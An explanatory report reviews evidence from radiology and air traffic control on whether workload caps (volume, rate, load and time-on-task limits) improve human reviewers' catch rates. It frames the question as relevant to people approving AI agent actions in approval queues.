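# Workload caps for human reviewers: evidence from radiology and air traffic control, and what it implies for AI agent approval queues

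## What is a workload cap, and how is a reviewer's catch rate measured?

A workload cap is an explicit limit on how much a reviewer may handle, set by a law, a professional guideline or an employer. The rationale is that people who check a stream of items for a few dangerous ones may miss more of them when they check too many, too fast or for too long. Most of the evidence in this report comes from radiology and air traffic control. The question of whether to cap workloads now also arises for people who supervise AI agents.

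A radiologist examines medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, and writes a report for the doctor who requested them. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, stresses that the report is an opinion, informed by the patient's history and earlier images, and that reading a scan is seldom a yes-or-no decision. Screening comes closest to one. In breast screening, a radiologist reads mammograms of women without symptoms and decides whether to recall each woman for further tests. Three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America are likely to have cancer, according to the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe's review *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

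An air traffic controller keeps aircraft a required distance apart within a block of airspace called a sector. The controller's instructions change the traffic, so controllers partly set their own workload. The National Research Council's *Workload and Vigilance* (1997) describes how busy controllers spend less time on each aircraft, drop minor tasks, stack aircraft or keep them out of the sector. Because controllers manage live traffic rather than mark finished items right or wrong, researchers usually count operational errors, the older US term for cases where a controller lets aircraft come closer than the required separation.

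An AI agent is a language model that can take actions such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or spending money. Many agents pause before certain actions and ask a person to approve or reject them, and the proposals awaiting a decision form an approval queue. Reviewing these proposals is more like radiology screening than air traffic control, because each proposal is a separate item and most are harmless. But the agent may sit idle until the reviewer answers, so slow review immediately delays its work.

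### Four kinds of limit

Workload caps differ in what they restrict:

- A volume cap limits items per shift or per day. US rules for the laboratory staff who screen cervical smears, for instance, allow at most 100 slides in 24 hours.
- A rate cap limits items per hour or sets a minimum time per item, say 30 approvals an hour or two minutes for each.
- A load limit restricts how much one person handles at once or within an hour, such as 15 aircraft in a controller's sector.
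- A time-on-task limit restricts continuous work before a break, such as two hours at the radar screen and then half an hour away from it.

Volume caps and rate caps limit different things. A reviewer with a volume cap of 100 items a day can still rush through all 100 in a morning, while one with only a rate cap can work at a slow pace for fourteen hours. Any cap can also produce overflow, the items that arrive after the reviewer has reached the limit, and someone has to decide whether those items wait, go to another person or pass unchecked.

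### Counting what a reviewer misses

Suppose 10,000 items pass through a queue and 50 of them are bad. The base rate, the share of all items that are bad, is 0.5%. The catch rate is the share of those 50 that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of the 9,950 harmless items that the reviewer flags. The three invented reviewers below each see all 10,000 items.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
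|---|---|---|---|
| Bad items flagged, of 50 | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| Bad items missed | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Harmless items flagged, of 9,950 | 398 | 48 | 0 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| False alarm rate | 4% | 0.5% | 0% |
| All errors per 1,000 items | 40.8 | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| Misses per 1,000 items | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Reviewer C approves everything without looking and makes the fewest errors. Reviewer A catches the most bad items but makes the most errors, because harmless items outnumber bad ones by 199 to 1 and most of A's errors are false alarms. An "error rate per 1,000 items" can therefore fall even when the catch rate drops sharply.

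Counting only the misses helps, but misses per 1,000 items still depend on the base rate. If the stream held 100 bad items and A still caught 80% of them, A's misses would double to 2 per 1,000 with no change in A's performance. This matters when comparing busy and quiet shifts, because the patients who arrive on a busy night may be sicker.

A and B differ in only one respect, the decision threshold, which is how much evidence a reviewer needs before flagging an item. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tasks, separates the threshold from the ability to tell bad items from harmless ones. It uses two numbers:

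d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The first number, d′, measures the ability to discriminate, and c measures the threshold. For A, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.75), or 2.59. For B it is 0 − (−2.59), which is the same. But c rises from 0.45 for A to 1.29 for B. B discriminates exactly as well as A, demands more evidence, misses two and a half times as many bad items and looks far more accurate on the overall count. (The vocabulary is a trap here: in medicine "sensitivity" means the catch rate, while psychologists use the word for d′.)

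Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which items were bad, and in practice that is the hard part. Brady gives a common working definition of a radiologist's error as a substantial departure from what a consensus of peers would have reported, and notes that many supposed errors are reasonable differences of opinion. He cites an error rate of 3–5% in day-to-day practice and about 30% in retrospective studies. These figures need not conflict, because several of the retrospective studies he lists began with patients who turned out to have a disease and went back to their earlier images. That comes close to measuring a miss rate, whereas the daily figure covers all examinations, including normal ones.

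Hindsight also inflates the count. In one of Brady's examples, reviewers reread the earlier mammograms of women who were later diagnosed with cancer. They found signs of cancer in 41% when they did not know the outcome and in 75% when they did.

### Why a busy reviewer might miss more

The simplest explanation is that reviewers rush. A reviewer with 200 items to clear in a shift has half as long for each as a reviewer with 100. Models of visual search include a "quitting threshold", the time a person will look before deciding that nothing is there, and a long queue probably lowers it. Laboratory monitoring tasks offer some support for this. According to the National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people detect fewer signals when events come faster, for example at 30 a minute instead of 5. Experimenters found the same when they kept the share of events that were signals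 constant, so pace has an effect even when signals don't become rarer relative to other events.

Fatigue is the next possible cause of misses, and research on it goes back to the Second World War. British airborne radar observers searching for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more blips on their screens as their watches wore on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test Mackworth built. A pointer moved around a blank dial one step each second and occasionally skipped a step, which the participant had to report. There were 12 skips in 20 minutes, a base rate of 1%.

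Over a two-hour session, accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then declined more slowly. This fall in the catch rate with time on a monitoring task is called the vigilance decrement. Participants who took a 30-minute break after the first 30 minutes recovered fully, and others improved sharply when a telephone message urged them to try harder. The improvement after the message suggests that exhaustion alone doesn't explain the decline.

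The size and generality of the decrement are still open to argument. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies and found that the full decline occurred within about 35 minutes. It was small for stationary signals and larger for moving ones, which he attributed to tired eyes. He also complained that most participants had had almost no practice, and called the decrement "more presumed than established". Later literature reviews describe it as well established in the laboratory. Real work may differ. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, warn that expertise and the importance of the task may limit the comparison with laboratory studies, and a large trial in English breast screening found no decrement.

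Habit can also cause misses, even when a reviewer has enough time and energy. Somebody who has pressed "approve" two hundred times in a row may press it again before registering the content of the next item. In laboratory searches, observers sometimes give the usual answer even though they know a target was there, and correct it if the software allows. A short queue of nearly identical harmless requests could cause the same kind of miss as a long one.

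Finally, reviewers tend to miss a larger share of bad items when bad items are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with untrained observers who looked for tools in cluttered images designed to share some of the ambiguity of X-rays. The task stayed the same, but in one condition half of a few hundred images contained a tool, and in the other only 1 or 2% of 2,000 did (accounts of the experiment differ on the exact figure). Misses rose significantly when tools were rare, and false alarms fell. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that across many later experiments of this type, lower prevalence alone has raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40%.

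Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 mammography cases, half of them with cancer, to a hospital's ordinary workload over many months. Radiologists also read the same cases as a test set. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that they missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the test. Rarity may not account for the whole gap, because the clinic and the test differ in other ways too. In contrast, the experiment in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

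The losses may be much worse at still lower base rates. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analyzed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

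Most of the prevalence effect is a shift from reviewer A's behavior toward reviewer B's. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, the decision threshold rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while observers' ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the most extreme results, which can be a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift was larger when observers learned after every trial whether they had been right. Radiologists rarely get feedback that quickly, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect in clinical practice.

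Rarity and fatigue are harder to separate than this list suggests. In many vigilance experiments, too, participants' threshold for reporting a signal rose while their ability to perceive one stayed the same. A possible reason, given in the National Academies Press chapter, is that participants gradually learn how rare signals are. If so, some of what looks like fatigue is adjustment to that rarity. But this probably isn't the full explanation, because Mackworth's participants recovered after a half-hour break, and they are unlikely to have forgotten in that time how rarely the pointer skipped.

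The cause matters because a cap affects some of these mechanisms but has little effect on others. A rate cap gives the reviewer more time for each item, and a time-on-task limit gives rest. A volume cap can do some of both. None of them changes the proportion of bad items. If a reviewer's load falls from 200 items a day to 100 at a base rate of 0.5%, there are still, on average, 199 harmless items for each bad one. The reviewer now sees a bad item every second day instead of every day, and the mix reinforces habit and expectation just as much as before.

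Extra time also does not reliably undo the effect of rarity. Wolfe and his colleagues tested seven remedies in the laboratory, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one, short bursts of trials with frequent targets and immediate feedback, raised detection of rare targets. It also raised false alarms. However, Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment by Rich and others in which an enforced delay reduced the shift in threshold. A minimum time per item might therefore slightly reduce the effect of rarity, but the main reason to set one is to keep reviewers from rushing.

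## Do radiologists make more errors on busier shifts?

If hurry and fatigue cause misses, a radiologist's error rate should rise with shift volume, the number of examinations they interpret in a shift. One American hospital that tracked this in detail detected about 1.6 errors per 1,000 examinations on light shifts and 2.6 on heavier ones. Much of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Two other studies link errors to heavy workloads, but they compared whole shifts or whole days, which would show a gap even if volume had no effect on the risk per examination.

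### Error rates by shift volume at one hospital

Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, used the quality records of a large academic medical center. Its 16 current and former neuroradiologists, who specialize in scans of the brain, spine, head and neck, read more than 250,000 CT and MRI examinations between 2014 and 2020. The researchers grouped shifts by the number of examinations read, then divided each group's total errors by its total examinations. Ten errors across 1,000 shifts of 40 examinations would give a rate of 10 in 40,000, or 0.25 per 1,000 examinations. They left out shifts of ten or fewer examinations, many of which were probably catch-up work on administrative days.

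The recorded errors came from addenda, which are corrections that radiologists attach to finished reports, and from peer review. Whenever neuroradiologists worked a clinical shift, a computer gave them three randomly chosen examinations to check. They scored each one on RADPEER, the peer-review scale of the American College of Radiology (ACR). ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary* defines a score of 1 as agreement with the original report, 2 as an "understandable miss", and 3 as a miss on a finding that radiologists should get right most of the time. An added "a" means that the discrepancy is unlikely to matter clinically, and a "b" means that it probably does. At this hospital, two more neuroradiologists or the whole division then reviewed every 2 and 3 to reach a consensus score.

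The records contained 643 errors, or 2.36 per 1,000 examinations, and 590 of them were scored 2b or 3b. Ivanovic and colleagues then divided the shifts into two, three and four groups by volume, each time choosing the cutoffs that best fitted the data.

| Number of groups | Examinations per shift | Errors per 1,000 examinations | Odds ratio against the lightest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 26 or fewer | 1.59 | |
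| | 27 or more | 2.58 | 1.63 (p < 0.001) |
| Three | 19 or fewer | 1.34 | |
| | 20–28 | 1.88 | 1.40 (p = 0.10) |
| | 29 or more | 2.60 | 1.94 (p < 0.001) |
| Four | 24 or fewer | 1.59 | |
| | 25–66 | 2.44 | 1.54 (p < 0.001) |
| | 67–90 | 3.03 | 1.91 (p < 0.001) |
| | 91 or more | 2.07 | 1.30 (p = 0.25) |

When errors are this rare, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of rates, so 1.63 means an error rate about 63% higher. The absolute difference is small: on shifts with more than 26 examinations, the hospital detected one more error per 1,000 examinations, or one more every 20 shifts for a radiologist who reads 50 examinations a shift.

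The paper exaggerates two comparisons. It describes the error rate at 67–90 examinations as 226% higher than the rate at 19 or fewer. The rates are 3.03 and 1.34, so the first is 2.26 times the second, or 126% higher. The paper also estimates that limiting shifts to 19 examinations could reduce errors by 57%. A fall from 2.36 to 1.34 is a 43% reduction, and 57% is the share of errors that would remain. Even a 43% reduction would require that volume causes the whole difference and that the hospital hires enough radiologists to read the remaining examinations on equally light shifts.

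The drop above 90 examinations doesn't fit neatly with the idea that more work always means more errors. Ivanovic and colleagues attribute it to small numbers, since few shifts were that large and the hospital had recorded no errors at many of those volumes. That seems reasonable, but it also means we can't tell from these data whether the risk keeps rising above 90, levels off or falls. Shifts that large may also consist mostly of scans that are quick to read.

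### Why comparing whole shifts exaggerates the effect

Ivanovic and colleagues counted errors per examination. Comparing the shifts on which a radiologist made an error with the rest would nearly always show that the error shifts were busier, because a 60-case shift offers twice as many chances for an error as a 30-case shift.

Suppose a department runs 1,000 shifts of 30 cases and 1,000 shifts of 60, and its radiologists make 2 errors per 1,000 cases on both kinds of shift. The 30-case shifts produce 60 errors and the 60-case shifts produce 120. If each error falls on a different shift, the shifts with an error average 50 cases and the shifts without one average 44.5. A researcher comparing these averages would conclude that busy shifts are more dangerous, although every case carried the same risk.

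The size of this artifact is easy to estimate. If errors are rare and each examination carries the same risk, the average volume of the shifts with an error is about

m + s²/m

where m is the average volume of all shifts and s is its standard deviation. In the example, m is 45 and s is 15, which gives 50. The more shifts vary in size, the larger the false gap becomes.

The largest study of the subject, *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018), analyzed 2,922,377 examinations from 2015 at a teleradiology practice, whose radiologists read scans remotely. A second radiologist or an internal quality check flagged possible errors, and a committee confirmed 4,294 major discrepancies, or 0.15% of examinations (radRounds' *Radiologists Make More Mistakes When Working Longer Hours* mistakenly gives the rate as 1.5%).

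Shifts with a major discrepancy averaged 119 examinations, against 67.6 for all shifts, but a constant error rate per examination would produce about the same gap. Busier shifts give more chances for an error. Given the spread of shift volumes at the practice (standard deviation 60.2), shifts with an error would be expected to average 121 examinations even if volume did not affect the risk per examination. Allowing for shifts with more than one error lowers this prediction slightly.

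Higher volume may still have increased errors at the practice. The largest shifts may have contained the most plain X-rays, which are quicker to read than CT or MRI scans, and these easier cases could have hidden an effect of workload. Checking this would require errors per examination at each shift volume, preferably for one type of scan at a time.

Hanna and colleagues' result on speed has the same flaw. Radiologists read about 13 examinations an hour on shifts with a major discrepancy and 11 an hour on shifts without one. If two shifts are equally long, the faster one includes more examinations and so more chances for error. The standard deviation on error-free shifts was 6.8 an hour. If fast and slow shifts are equally long, the formula therefore predicts about 15 an hour on shifts with an error, which is more than the 13 observed. Experiments in which researchers set the reading speed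 are a better test of whether haste causes misses.

The timing of the errors is harder to dismiss. Discrepancies occurred a mean of nine hours and a median of ten hours into the shift, and their count peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. If errors were spread evenly over a ten-hour shift, the mean would be five hours, so the figures suggest a steep rise toward the end. But the counts would have to be divided by the number of examinations read in each hour to show that risk rose, because errors would also pile up late in the shift if the work did. Longer shifts were more likely to include an error, but they also contain more examinations, so this finding is open to the same objection as the finding on volume. Discrepancies were somewhat more common after more consecutive days of work, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

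Time of day may also make the effect of workload harder to isolate, because teleradiologists read many scans at night. The review *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites major discrepancy rates of 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and CT. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rates were 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. These rates are per examination, so they don't rise simply because a shift has more cases. A practice whose longest shifts ran through the night could record more errors on those shifts partly because of the hour.

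In a Dutch study, radiologists' workload on days when they made an error averaged 121% of their usual daily workload (p = 0.008). According to Allegretto's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?*, a team led by Ömer Kasalak at the University of Groningen collected 49 CT reports with an addendum that described an error in the original, all from office days between 7:30 a.m. and 6 p.m. The team measured workload in relative value units, which give more weight to examinations that take more work, and divided each radiologist's total on the day of the error by that person's daily average. In 15 of the 49 cases, the radiologist had done less than usual that day.

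Comparing each radiologist's workload with their own norm removes the differences between fast and slow radiologists, and relative value units are a fairer measure of work than a count of scans. But the team still compared days, and busy days offer more chances for error even if each scan is no riskier. If a radiologist alternates between days at 50% and days at 150% of their average workload, with the same error rate per scan on both, three quarters of the errors will fall on the heavy days, and the average workload on error days will be 125%.

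The more each radiologist's output varied from day to day, the more of the Groningen result this artifact explains. If the standard deviation was 20% of the average, the artifact alone would give 104%, and most of the excess over 100% in the reported 121% would need another explanation. If it was 46%, the artifact would account for the whole result. Variation that large is plausible for doctors at a university hospital who spend some days partly on teaching or meetings.

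Kasalak's team also found no significant increase in errors toward the end of the day. This doesn't contradict Hanna and colleagues' findings, because an office day that ends at 6 p.m. ends at about the point when the teleradiologists' errors peaked.

### A comparison of matched examinations

One way to avoid the problem is to sample examinations instead of shifts. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2023) did this in *Factors Associated With Neuroradiologic Diagnostic Errors*, a case-control study that compared examinations with known errors to similar ones without errors. They took 564 examinations with an error from the same hospital's quality records. For each, they randomly chose two error-free examinations of the same type read by the same radiologist, or one if they could find only one, for a total of 1,019. Busy shifts contribute more examinations to both groups, which removes the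 artifact from the comparison. In the invented department above, examinations with and without an error would both come from shifts that averaged 50 cases.

Examinations with an error came from shifts that averaged 50.0 examinations, and the matched examinations came from shifts that averaged 45.4. An earlier comparison of whole shifts from the same records found averages of 46.6 for shifts with an error and 34.1 for shifts without. The gap was more than 12 examinations in the earlier comparison and fewer than 5 in the matched one, so the artifact is large, but some association remains after its removal.

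The odds ratio for shift volume was 1.22, and 1.27 after adjustment for the other factors (both p < 0.001). Judging by the gap and spread in shift volumes, these ratios probably refer to an increase of one standard deviation, about 23 examinations. If so, the odds of error are roughly a quarter higher for a scan read on a 50-examination shift than for a similar scan read by the same radiologist on a 27-examination shift.

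Rushing alone may not explain radiologists' errors on busy shifts. Examinations with an error had taken slightly longer than those without (16.3 minutes against 14.8, measured from the completion of the previous report), and after adjustment, longer interpretation times were associated with more errors (odds ratio 1.18). This doesn't show that slow reading causes mistakes, because difficult scans take longer and are easier to get wrong, and interruptions could both lengthen a reading and cause a miss. Time per case is therefore a poor guide to how carefully a radiologist read a scan unless one also knows how hard the case was.

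Weekend readings also had higher odds of error (adjusted odds ratio 1.69), and on weekends neither shift volume nor interpretation time was significantly associated with error. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology*, weekend readings made up 20.4% of the examinations with an error and 13.8% of the others. Those percentages represent only about 115 and 141 examinations, too few to rule out an effect of volume on weekends.

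Both studies by Ivanovic's group therefore avoid the whole-shift bias, while Hanna's volume and speed comparisons and Kasalak's do not. But the two studies don't independently confirm each other, because they draw on largely the same errors by the same small group of specialists and share any flaw in how the hospital found those errors.

### Case mix, undetected errors and the choice of cutoff

Busy shifts may differ from quiet ones in what the scans contain. The 2024 study did not adjust for this and counted a normal head CT the same as a complicated MRI. Ivanovic and colleagues suggest that high-volume shifts may have more simple or negative scans, in which case the table understates the effect of volume. The table could also overstate the effect if patients on busy shifts are sicker, since errors per 1,000 examinations would rise even if radiologists caught the same share of abnormalities.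 The matched study partly addresses this by comparing scans of the same type, but two head CTs can differ greatly in difficulty.

In *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations*, physicians with a higher average daily volume had fewer incomplete examinations. They also had fewer examinations with abnormalities, so the difference may reflect an easier case mix rather than better work. The study compares different physicians, so it can't show how one physician's work changes on a busier day.

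Undetected errors are a more serious problem. Ivanovic and colleagues acknowledge that their methods found only a fraction of the errors, and cite major error rates of 2–6% across radiology. If those rates applied at their hospital, the 2.36 per 1,000 in its records would mean that it recorded only one error in every 8 to 25. Checking every scan finds far more errors. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants disagreed with 144 of 993 overnight CT and MRI reports (14.5%), and 5.6% of the reports had a discrepancy serious enough to alter treatment. Trainees wrote those reports and presumably make more errors than specialists, but the gap is still very large.

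When so few errors are found, a small change in the share found can look like a change in how many errors radiologists make. Suppose the neuroradiologists made 30 errors per 1,000 examinations on every shift. If the hospital found 5.3% of them on shifts of up to 26 examinations and 8.6% on larger shifts, it would record 1.59 and 2.58 errors per 1,000 examinations, and the entire difference would come from how many errors it found.

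This could happen if busy shifts included more patients who later had another scan, since a follow-up scan gives someone a reason to look at the first one again and write an addendum. Random peer review doesn't have this problem, because the computer picks examinations regardless of what happens to the patient. The 2024 paper pools errors from the two sources, so analyzing the peer-review errors separately would be a useful check. The matched study offers some reassurance, because emergency and inpatient scans, which one might expect to get the most follow-up, were not significantly more common among the errors (63.7% against 59.9%).

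*Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, a newer study of emergency reports, avoids most of the uncertainty about detection because it gives a correction rate for all 8,338 reports that 14 junior radiologists wrote over 19 day shifts and 18 night shifts. Reviewers corrected 25.1% of the daytime reports and 21.9% of the nighttime ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). But the study didn't compare busy shifts with quiet ones, so it doesn't test the effect of volume. The high correction rate also suggests that many of the corrections were minor.

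The cutoffs in the 2024 study also call for caution. Ivanovic and colleagues tested dividing lines at every examination count for two groups, every four examinations for three groups and every ten for four groups. They kept the lines that gave the most statistically significant split. A search like this finds a "best" line even when risk rises smoothly, and it tends to exaggerate the difference between the groups. The p-values are also too small, because the standard calculation assumes the researchers chose the line before seeing the data.

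Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The published rates imply about 96 errors on shifts of up to 26 examinations and 547 on larger ones, which puts the difference more than four standard errors from zero. Searching several dozen possible cutoffs would rarely produce a difference that large by chance. The size of the effect is less certain. Shifts above the cutoff probably averaged about 30 more examinations than those below it, in which case the slope in the matched study would predict odds of error about 37% higher, not 63%.

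There is little reason to treat 26, or any other number in the table, as a point where reading becomes unsafe. The lowest dividing line moved from 26 to 19 to 24 as the number of groups changed, and the difference between shifts of up to 19 and shifts of 20–28 was not statistically significant. Ivanovic and colleagues nonetheless recommend limiting shifts to a range of 19–26 examinations. They tested none of these lines on a second set of data, and they advise each institution to analyze its own. (Whether anyone should mandate such limits is a matter of dispute among radiologists.)

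A cap of 26 examinations per shift would also allow different hourly rates depending on the shift's length. At this hospital, it would allow 4.3 an hour on the six-hour evening shifts and 2.2 on weekend shifts that lasted twelve hours. On a standard nine-hour day, it would allow just under three an hour, which is stricter than the Japanese College of Radiology's recommended maximum of four.

*The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites earlier work that found significantly more errors when radiologists read more than 20 CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis in a day. In the paper's own survey of 35 radiologists in the south of France, 80% said they read more than 20 CT scans in a four-hour shift.

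## Do faster reading and longer hours cause missed findings?

Shift records don't separate the effects of reading speed, hours worked and scan difficulty. A few experiments have done so by setting the reading pace or by testing radiologists both fresh and tired. Radiologists missed more findings when they had half their normal time. After a day's work, their accuracy fell by a few points in some tests and did not fall in others. No one has shown that radiologists find more when they are made to read more slowly than normal.

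### Reading at twice the normal speed

In the most direct test of speed, Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues at Monmouth Medical Center in New Jersey studied only five experienced radiologists. They first determined how long each normally took to read a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis. The average was 10 minutes and 9 seconds, according to Keen (2015) in *The tradeoff dilemma*. Each then read 12 scans at normal speed and 12 others, of similar complexity, in half the time. The radiologists worked at their usual workstations, and another experienced radiologist checked their reports and classified the misses as major or minor.

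The five radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 readings (10%) at normal speed and 16 in 60 (27%) at double speed (p = 0.032). Five of the 16 were on the simplest scans, so the radiologists missed more than just subtle findings when they read faster. Two of them made more mistakes than the others at both speeds.

Four of the five readers had more major misses when they read faster, and the fifth had fewer. The fifth reader's result is only weak evidence that some people read better at speed, because each person read just 12 scans at each speed. Even if every reader's true miss rate rose from 10% to 27%, at least one of the five would have fewer misses at the faster speed by chance about a third of the time.

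The small sample also weakens the main result. The p-value was calculated as if the 60 readings at each speed were independent, but they came from the same five radiologists. If speed made no difference and each radiologist were equally likely to do better or worse when reading faster, at least four of the five would still do worse about one time in five. In a 2015 interview, *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with a case mix closer to an average workload. Detecting a rise in major misses from 2% to 3% with the usual 80% power would take about 3,800 scans at each speed, rather than 60.

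Doubling the pace is also a bigger change than most busy shifts bring. In Hanna and colleagues' study, teleradiologists read about 18% faster on shifts with a major error than on shifts without one. Nobody knows whether a speed-up of that size causes about a fifth of the harm that doubling does, more than that, or none.

Evidence from ordinary practice suggests that modest differences in speed matter less. *Computed tomographic colonography*, a study of CT scans that look for growths in the bowel, compared radiologists by the time they spent on scans they called normal. It reports that each 16% increase in reading time, about five minutes on an average scan, went with a 1% increase in the detection rate for polyps (p = 0.028). Even this small gain may not come from the extra time, since slower radiologists may differ from faster ones in training, patients or hospital. A two-year study at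 a London teaching hospital, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020), attributed errors less to reporting speed than to other human and technical factors.

Comparing fast readers with slow ones can mislead in either direction. Expert radiologists find abnormalities faster than trainees and also make fewer errors. In Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, the radiologists Muroff and Berlin object to assuming that a fast colleague must be careless, and to drawing broad conclusions from studies with small numbers of readers and scans.

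Radiologists can also save time without spending less of it looking at the images, because part of their time goes to writing the report. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), simulated AI drafts cut the average reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds, or 24%, with no significant difference in clinically significant errors. The researchers had planted one to three mistakes in half of the drafts. But this was a pilot study, which can easily fail to detect a modest increase in errors.

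### Does more time to look always help?

Experiments with short viewing times suggest that the benefit of looking longer levels off. Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1988), in *Lung lesions*, showed four observers chest X-rays of 40 patients with obvious lung cancers, 40 with subtle ones and 40 healthy people. The observers viewed each X-ray for a quarter of a second, one second, four seconds or as long as they liked. They missed more cancers in the two shorter viewings than in four seconds, but did about as well in four seconds as with unlimited time. They noticed nearly all the obvious cancers in a quarter of a second, but missed some of the subtle ones even with unlimited time.

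Four seconds is not a safe minimum for clinical work. Two thirds of the patients in this experiment had cancer, and the task involved one disease on a single flat image. A radiologist in a clinic has to look for any abnormality, report where it is and compare it with earlier scans.

Lawyers have tried to judge care by the time spent per image. In a 2020 malpractice case, a radiologist had spent 6 minutes and 27 seconds on a CT scan of the head and neck and allegedly missed a bleed around the brain. The patient's lawyer argued that half a second per image was careless. But a typical private-practice workload is equivalent to about 34 abdominal CT scans a day, with an average of 679 images each, which leaves only 1.1 seconds per image in a seven-hour day without interruptions. Technicians can also reconstruct the same scan in slices 1 or 5 millimeters thick. A minimum time per image would require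 five times as long for the 1-millimeter version, while a minimum time per case would be the same for both.

A minimum of either kind may do little when reviewers miss findings because the findings are rare. Forcing observers to respond more slowly was among the remedies that failed in experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, although the observers weren't radiologists. Wolfe writes in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that the laboratory tested its remedies mostly on X-rays of baggage. In a related experiment, Kunar, Rich and Wolfe showed half of the items in a display first and the rest a second later, and this did not improve detection of rare targets either.

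Yet people who choose to search for longer find more. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* tested 141 students who looked for a T among 24 similar shapes, with a T present in 10% of the displays. Students who took longer to answer "absent" were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79, which is very high for behavior of this kind. A likely reason for the different results is that observers who have already decided can wait out a forced delay without searching. *Errors in visual search* also found that misses of clearly visible targets looked almost random, and it suggests that little except more time and more attention will reduce them.

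In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff proposed a simpler remedy, letting observers take back a hasty answer. An undo button would be an easy alternative to a slower pace, but two later research groups failed to reproduce the benefit Fleck and Mitroff found.

Extra time can also produce false alarms. Christensen and colleagues found that when trainee radiologists reported something late in a search, it was more likely to be a false finding than a real one. A study of minimum review times therefore has to count false alarms as well as misses.

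### Accuracy before and after a day's work

Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues tested the effects of fatigue by having radiologists read images before and after a day of clinical work. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton review three of these studies and a later experiment by Hanna and others on the effect of a night shift.

| Task | Readers | Rested | After work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures on bone X-rays | 40 radiologists and trainees | AUC 0.885 | AUC 0.852 |
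| Lung nodules on chest CT | 22 trainees | 79% | 75% |
| Lung nodules on chest CT | 22 qualified radiologists | no significant difference | |
| Major fractures on CT after multiple injuries | two different groups of 20 | AUC 0.944 | AUC 0.945 |
| Bone X-rays, after a night shift | 12 radiologists and trainees | AUC 0.926 | AUC 0.806 |

The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Like d′, it doesn't depend on where a reader sets the decision threshold, so a fall in AUC is a different problem from the prevalence effect.

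On the bell-curve model behind d′, the two measures are related by

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve back into a proportion. The fall from 0.885 to 0.852 then corresponds to a fall in d′ from about 1.70 to 1.48. For a reader who keeps the false alarm rate at 10%, the catch rate would drop from 66% to 58%. A loss of 0.033 in AUC sounds trivial, but at that threshold it means missing about a quarter more fractures.

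Experience may protect readers, since only the trainees in the nodule study got worse, by four percentage points. The study of multiple injuries found no loss among radiologists who had worked for eight hours, but it compared them with different people from earlier experiments, so differences between the groups could have hidden an effect. None of the three studies tested whether the readers who felt most tired or had the most eye strain were the least accurate.

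Sistrom and colleagues tested trainees throughout a simulated eight-hour shift in critical care radiology, which can show when accuracy starts to fall in a way that tests before and after work can't. Performance declined gradually. The decline became statistically significant at six hours, though a study with more trainees might have detected it sooner. Ruutiainen and colleagues examined 8,062 images that ten trainees read in real practice, on shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies affected 2% of the reports from the last two hours and 1% of the earlier ones. Because these are rates per report, they fill part of the gap in Hanna and colleagues' finding that more errors occur late in long shifts. However, the study covered only ten trainees, and the patients may have differed in the last two hours.

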